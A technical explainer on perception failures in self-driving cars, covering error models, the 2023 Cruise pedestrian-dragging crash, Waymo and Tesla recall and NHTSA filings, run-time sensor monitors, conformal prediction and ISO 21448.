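PKL evaluates one moment in a recording, so it cannot show whether the car would have recovered a second later. A simulator can, but realistic camera images and lidar scans are hard to simulate. A perception error model removes the need for them by adding errors to the simulator's true list of objects before the planner receives it.

Engineers run the real detector on labelled recordings and compare its output with the labels. They then fit a statistical model of its errors, such as how the miss rate varies with distance, occlusion and weather. In simulation, this model removes objects, shifts them or adds false ones at the fitted rates, and the planner drives using the altered set of objects.

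The model must also reproduce how long errors last. The detector in the earlier example misses an object in 5% of frames, at ten frames per second. If the misses are independent, it misses the object for at least half a second about once in 94 hours of following it, but if each miss makes the next one 90% likely, this happens about 118 times an hour. A simulation with independent misses would therefore make the planner look much safer than it is.

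Error models take little compute to run and let engineers change one kind of error at a time. But they can only reproduce errors that occur in the recordings, and few recordings show a pedestrian who has just been hit by another car.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The reports are partly redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

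The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at 5.5 mph |
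| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has accelerated to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the approaching Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software drops her track |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking at 19.1 mph |
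| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi accelerated by 8 mph while the woman was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react to what followed.

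By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for that possibility, so the self-driving car did not slow down.

After the Nissan hit the woman, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, an unclassified obstacle that it treated as a possible person. This safeguard worked without a correct label, but the braking command came late, 0.53 seconds after she entered the lane. In that time, the car covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres.

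The technical investigation found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact. Stopping within 6.6 metres from 18.4 mph requires a deceleration of about 5 m/s² if the brakes act at once, or about 7 m/s² if they take 0.2 seconds to act. A car can brake at either rate on a dry road.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

The robotaxi's collision software used the tracks from just before the impact to classify the collision. By then the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and the estimate of her position was wrong. The software identified a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and she was now under the car.

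It then began to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. An error in its map contributed to this decision. The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the robotaxi's left wide-angle camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

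The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them.

The Nissan's driver hit the woman without braking first and then fled. Cruise's main report concluded that the crash would not have happened otherwise. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete, because a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to other people's mistakes. The Nissan's driver made the robotaxi's impact with her hard to avoid, but the dragging was the robotaxi's own error. The technical report acknowledges that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

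That report found no hardware or software fault. As in the Uber crash, the sensors had recorded the woman, so another sensor might not have helped. It would have been more useful for the car to keep a record that a struck pedestrian was somewhere nearby, and to stay still until it had located her.

Cruise then failed to proactively tell regulators and the press that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman considers the lack of disclosure, more than the crash itself, the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

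### What Waymo's recall filings distinguish

US manufacturers must describe safety defects in filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In three of its filings from 2025 and 2026, Waymo described cars that drove where or when they should not have. A better detector could have prevented only some of these failures.

The clearest detection failures involved construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones in six events in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these seven events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

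The filing does not give the number of the seven that had each cause, but the two causes need different fixes. If the software did not recognise the cones as a closure, it needs a better detector or a better way to interpret rows of cones. If it recognised the closure but gave higher priority to avoiding something in the open lane, a perfect detector would not have changed the decision. The June 2026 update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

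On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping, so the software had detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Measuring the water's depth might have made the decision easier, but the filing does not mention a measurement. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

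According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road.

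Planner-based metrics would miss the flood and school-bus failures because they compare the planner's decision with the one it would make from correct labels, and in both cases correct labels could have produced the same wrong decision. To find such errors, engineers have to compare the car's behaviour with traffic law or with what a careful driver would do.

### Failures after the remedies

In November 2025, Waymo updated how its software handles school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported school bus safety violations had happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

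At least one later case had a different cause. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software was uncertain about the signals and the worker gave it the wrong information, so a remedy that only changed the car's priorities would not have prevented this.

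The construction-zone remedy did not solve the problem either. All affected cars had the new software by 29 June 2026, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new filing, 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy in late November.

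Eleven incidents in 40 days are few compared with the number of construction zones the cars pass. In May, Waymo said that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026), which would mean about one incident per 36,000 passes. But that figure includes ordinary streets, so the rate on freeways could be much higher, and a car that enters a closed freeway lane may meet workers at high speed. The June update was not sufficient to prevent the November incidents, but it is unclear whether it made such incidents rarer.

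On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall to address how its cars behave at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had followed the directions of an officer who was then temporarily hidden, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If the car moved off because it could no longer detect the officer, the detector had worked and the software had failed to retain the instruction. This would resemble the Cruise crash, in which the software stopped tracking a person who was still there. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

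### Whether end-to-end networks reduce these errors

Most of these failures involve one part of the software interpreting another part's output. An end-to-end driving network is designed to avoid this. It is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a planned trajectory. Its parts exchange learned features instead of a list of objects. Many of these networks also produce object lists, which help engineers train and check them.

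Like feature-level fusion, this design can keep weak evidence that a score threshold would discard. If a parked van half hides a pedestrian, the features may still show signs of a person, and the network can learn to slow the car a little. Training also penalises perception errors according to their effect on the trajectory, much as a planner-based metric does.

But the network still learns from average loss over recorded drives, so rare situations have little influence on it. It can also learn shortcuts. When a driver in the recordings brakes for a pedestrian in heavy traffic, the car in front usually brakes too. A network that brakes only when the car in front does would be right most of the time, but it would not brake for a pedestrian when there is no car in front.

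The driving networks in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* also did much worse in unfamiliar scenes, even though they had no object list that could lose information. The tests compared these networks only with each other, so they do not show whether an end-to-end design does better than a modular one with equally good features.

Errors are also harder to trace in an end-to-end network. Koopman could establish when Cruise's software dropped the woman's track because the software had recorded its classifications and tracks. Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in school-bus violations and, in October 2025, found the calculation that caused them. If either company had used an end-to-end network without such intermediate results, investigators would have had only sensor data and a trajectory. Even if the network also produced an object list, a pedestrian on the list could have no influence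 on the planned path.

A modular design does not prevent such failures, though. Waymo released the faulty school-bus software to its whole fleet before it found the problem. Its newer design is a compromise that passes on both objects and learned features. This keeps some weak evidence and gives engineers something to inspect, but the design's separate check of the trajectories can also fail if it relies on the same wrong information.

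Engineers can partly make up for missing intermediate results by editing recordings. If they remove a pedestrian from the sensor data and the planned trajectory stays the same, the network was not responding to that pedestrian. Repeating this test over thousands of scenes would show which people and obstacles a network tends to ignore. The test works less well for closed lanes, because the car has to respond to a whole row of cones and signs, so removing one cone should not change the trajectory.

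## How a car can notice that its perception is failing

Engineers can look for a detector's weaknesses in labeled recordings, but a car has no labels during a drive to show when its detector is wrong. Run-time monitors are programs that look instead for signs that often accompany errors, such as a blurred image or disagreement between two sensors. A detector can fail without these signs, and they can appear while it is working well.

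### Image quality and blocked sensors

The simplest monitors examine the sensor data itself. A camera monitor can measure how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, how many pixels are completely white, and whether part of the image stays the same while the car moves. At 50 km/h the car travels 139 metres in ten seconds, so a patch that has not changed in that time is probably dirt on the lens. A lidar monitor can check for strong echoes from the sensor's own cover, and a radar monitor can check for an unusual lack of echoes from the roadside. Each monitor raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit.

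These monitors work well when mud covers the lens, but they can miss damage to a small part of the image. In a two-megapixel image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 40 metres away covers about 530 pixels, or 0.03% of the image. Glare that hides only the pedestrian hardly changes the average for the whole image.

The failures a monitor can catch also depend on what it measures. A monitor that checks only brightness, for example, can miss motion blur. No image-quality monitor reacts to an overturned lorry in a sharp, well-lit image.

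### Unfamiliar input

Other monitors examine the detector's internal features. Engineers calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for the training data. For a new frame with features z, the monitor then calculates

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance that trackers use for gating, applied to features instead of positions. The monitor raises an alarm if d is above a limit, such as the value that d stays below in 99% of familiar frames.

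Researchers often grade these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar frame gets a higher value than a random familiar one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the values for familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar frames also flags about 25% of the familiar ones at an AUROC of 0.95, and 5% at 0.99.

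An input's familiarity does not always predict whether the detector will make an error. A detector may recognise a pink lorry but miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street. The network may also turn a strange object into familiar features, for example when it labels an elephant a chair. These problems may explain why accounting for familiarity only slightly improved calibration on damaged data in *Query2Uncertainty*.

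### Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

A car can also run several networks on the same data and measure uncertainty by how much their outputs differ. This fails when the networks make the same error, which often happened with the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on letters.

Conformal prediction turns a detector's past errors into a margin with a guaranteed success rate. For position errors, engineers run the detector on n labelled pedestrians it was not trained on and sort the n errors by size. To contain the true position with probability 1 − α, they use the k-th smallest error as the margin, where

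k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 pedestrians and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th error is 1.2 metres, the planner can draw a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres around each new detection, and on average at least 95% of these circles will contain the pedestrian's true position. The guarantee holds for any detector and any pattern of errors if the new pedestrians come from the same distribution as the 999.

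Distribution shift breaks that condition. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of the pedestrians appear by day and 10% at night, the circles could contain 97% of the positions by day and only 77% at night, and the average would still be 95%. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for night, but they need enough labelled night data, and the car has to recognise which margin applies.

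A limit on misses can fail in the same way, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal's clear-day threshold did at night. A margin around each detection also does not protect a pedestrian the detector has missed.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

Real objects do not vanish, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a well-established track ends while the object should still be in open view. This check cannot catch objects that the system never tracked.

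A monitor can also compare the positions that two sensors report. Suppose a camera places a pedestrian at 55 metres with a standard error of 2 metres, and a lidar places them at 50 metres with a standard error of 0.2 metres. The 5-metre gap is 2.5 times its expected size of about 2 metres, which is too small to trigger an alarm set at 3 times. The monitor can detect a constant camera error that this single comparison would miss by averaging the gap over 16 frames. If the errors varied randomly from frame to frame, the average gap should be only about 0.5 metres, and a steady gap of 5 metres is ten times that.

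Comparing sensors works less well for misses. Take 100,000 pedestrians and two detectors that each miss 2% of them, with 5% of each detector's misses shared, as in the earlier braking example:

| Detectors that report the pedestrian | Pedestrians | Disagreement alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 96,136 | No |
| Only one | 3,728 | Yes |
| Neither | 136 | No |

A car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian already brakes for the 3,728 pedestrians. It misses only the remaining 136, and the disagreement check raises no alarm for them because neither detector reports them.

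Adjusting the check cannot solve this, because it receives only the two reports. When both detectors miss a pedestrian, the reports are the same as on an empty road:

P(alarm | both miss) = P(alarm | empty road)

Any rule that raised an alarm for the 136 cases would also raise one on every empty road. The car needs further evidence, such as an earlier track, lidar points that don't match any reported object, or vehicles ahead that brake for no apparent reason.

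### Obstacles without a class

Class-free obstacle detection finds occupied space without identifying what occupies it. A lidar version estimates the road surface and divides the space above it into cells. Each echo from a cell raises the log-odds that the cell is occupied, and each pulse that passes through lowers them. If a single echo implies a 70% probability of occupancy, it adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the log-odds. Starting from 50%, three echoes bring the probability to 93%, which may be enough to make the car brake for a fallen wardrobe or any other object that its detectors have no class for.

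The method still needs measurements of the object. At 50 metres, the vertical gap between the beams of the 64-beam lidar described earlier is 45 centimetres, so a beam has only a 44% chance of hitting a piece of debris 20 centimetres high. Steam, spray and blowing leaves also occupy space, and the car should usually drive through them.

Cameras can support class-free detection too, but the networks that estimate occupied space learn from recordings and, like other detectors, can fail on unfamiliar input. Searching images for anything that looks like an object also produces many false detections, as it did with Grounding DINO. A class-free detection made the Cruise robotaxi brake for the pedestrian, but too late.

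### A separate emergency brake

An emergency-braking channel has one task, so its software can be simpler than the main system's. The channel commonly divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes hard when this falls below a limit. The limit has to be short to avoid false alarms.

With a limit of 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake 21 metres from a stationary obstacle. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the car by 7.5 m/s², it stops after about 16 metres. At 108 km/h, the same channel starts braking 45 metres away, but the car needs 66 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle, but braking has cut its speed to about 64 km/h, which makes the crash much less severe.

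A backup channel protects against a failure of the main system only if the same fault doesn't also disable the backup. A separate computer helps when the main software crashes, but not when both computers rely on the same blinded camera. The backup must also be switched on, and Volvo's system was off in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because serious degradation is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, which makes it hard to use. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is degraded, and a monitor catches 99% of degraded frames but raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. In a million frames, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how the share of correct alarms depends on the false-alarm rate, at ten frames per second.

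| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.6 |
| 0.001% | 91% | 0.36 |

Waiting for three alarms in a row works well if false alarms are independent. The chance of three false alarms in a row is then one in a million, and about 99% of the remaining alarms are right. But a tunnel or a white lorry can cause false alarms for many frames. If each false alarm makes another in the next frame 90% likely, the chance of three in a row is 0.8%, and only about 1% of the remaining alarms are right.

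Knowing the conditions helps more. If the car is in a region with reported fog, where 1 frame in 10 is degraded, 92% of the original monitor's alarms are right. The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing down slightly after a false alarm does little harm, so weak evidence is enough for that, but stopping on a motorway requires much stronger evidence.

### The US investigation of Tesla's monitor

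Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how this kind of monitor can fail on the road. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crash reports.

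On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, although it is unclear whether these are among the nine. In each additional crash, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check on tracks could in principle have raised an alarm for the lost vehicles, but not for those that FSD never detected.

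Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This is weak support for the update, since an earlier warning does not necessarily prevent a crash, and the update apparently would not have affected the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated system also failed to give adequate warnings.

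The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the documents do not show how often FSD encountered glare or fog and warned the driver in time. There may have been more crashes, since Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. The agency is reviewing six more recent incidents.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks for counts of the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and misses. One request concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused more missed detections.

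The agency also requested the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catches situations cameras miss. The document's contents are not public, and its title is poor evidence of what the analysis found.

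### Tesla's position and the latest status

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, noted in 2025 that Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. But a driver who can see fog cannot tell how well the cameras are working in it. According to the July letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

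Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told Electrek that ordinary radar made perception worse, though he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Using raw pixel values could keep detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove fog or dust from the camera's view.

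Much of Tesla's detailed case is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing the answers it had marked confidential would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, false braking and "Radar Saves Us". At that point the case was still an open engineering analysis, the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

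### What the car can do after an alarm

If a monitor shows that the car can detect obstacles reliably only up to a distance R, the car can slow down until it can stop within that distance. With a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the highest suitable speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

For a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and decelerations of 7.5 m/s² on a dry road and half that on a wet one, this gives:

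| Reliable detection distance | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 76 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 20 m | 50 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h | 25 km/h |

R is hard to estimate because most monitors indicate only that something is wrong. Slowing down also makes a rear-end collision more likely if the traffic behind does not slow too.

A car with a driver can hand over control, but the driver needs time to look up, understand the situation and act. If the handover takes ten seconds, a car at 108 km/h travels 300 metres and needs enough working sensors to cover that distance safely. An alert immediately before a crash is therefore of little use. A robotaxi has no driver, so it has to reach a safe place by itself or wait for remote staff.

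Stopping is usually safe in a car park or on a quiet street, but it can be deadly in a motorway lane. A driver approaching at 108 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop. If fog hides the stopped car until it is 50 metres away, the driver hits it at about 104 km/h. The same fog that triggers a camera alarm can thus make stopping more dangerous. If the car has enough working sensors, it is often better to drive slowly to the hard shoulder or the next exit.

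Two fatal crashes in 2026 involved Teslas that had stopped on freeways with driver assistance engaged. One was in Mesa, Arizona (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). The other was on Interstate 4 in Florida, where troopers could not explain why the car had stopped (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using*). The crashes show that stopping on a freeway is dangerous, but they are not evidence that a false detection or a visibility alarm caused either stop.

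Most unnecessary braking is less serious. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed this separate investigation on the day it sent Tesla the July letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Monitors could therefore be somewhat more cautious, at least if the car responds by slowing down rather than stopping in a traffic lane.

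### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to address hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. If a detector misses people against a low sun, its poor performance in glare is the functional insufficiency and the low sun is the triggering condition. Manufacturers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts the system too much and stops watching the road.

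The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Improve the design or restrict where and when the car drives |
| **Unknown** | No specific action | Search for them in varied road tests and simulations, and keep looking after release |

Under the standard, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. The standard does not prescribe a maximum miss rate or a particular set of sensors. A manufacturer can use a monitor as part of its justification, but then has to show how the monitor itself performs in glare, fog and other triggering conditions.

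In its July letter, NHTSA asks which visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise and what forms of misuse Tesla considered during development. These questions overlap with ISO 21448, although the investigation is not based on that standard.

Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to deal with. If a triggering condition occurs on average once per million kilometres, there is a 37% chance that it will not occur during a million-kilometre test. Manufacturers therefore have to learn from cars already on the road, which is difficult if, like Tesla, they cannot consistently identify the relevant crashes in their own data.
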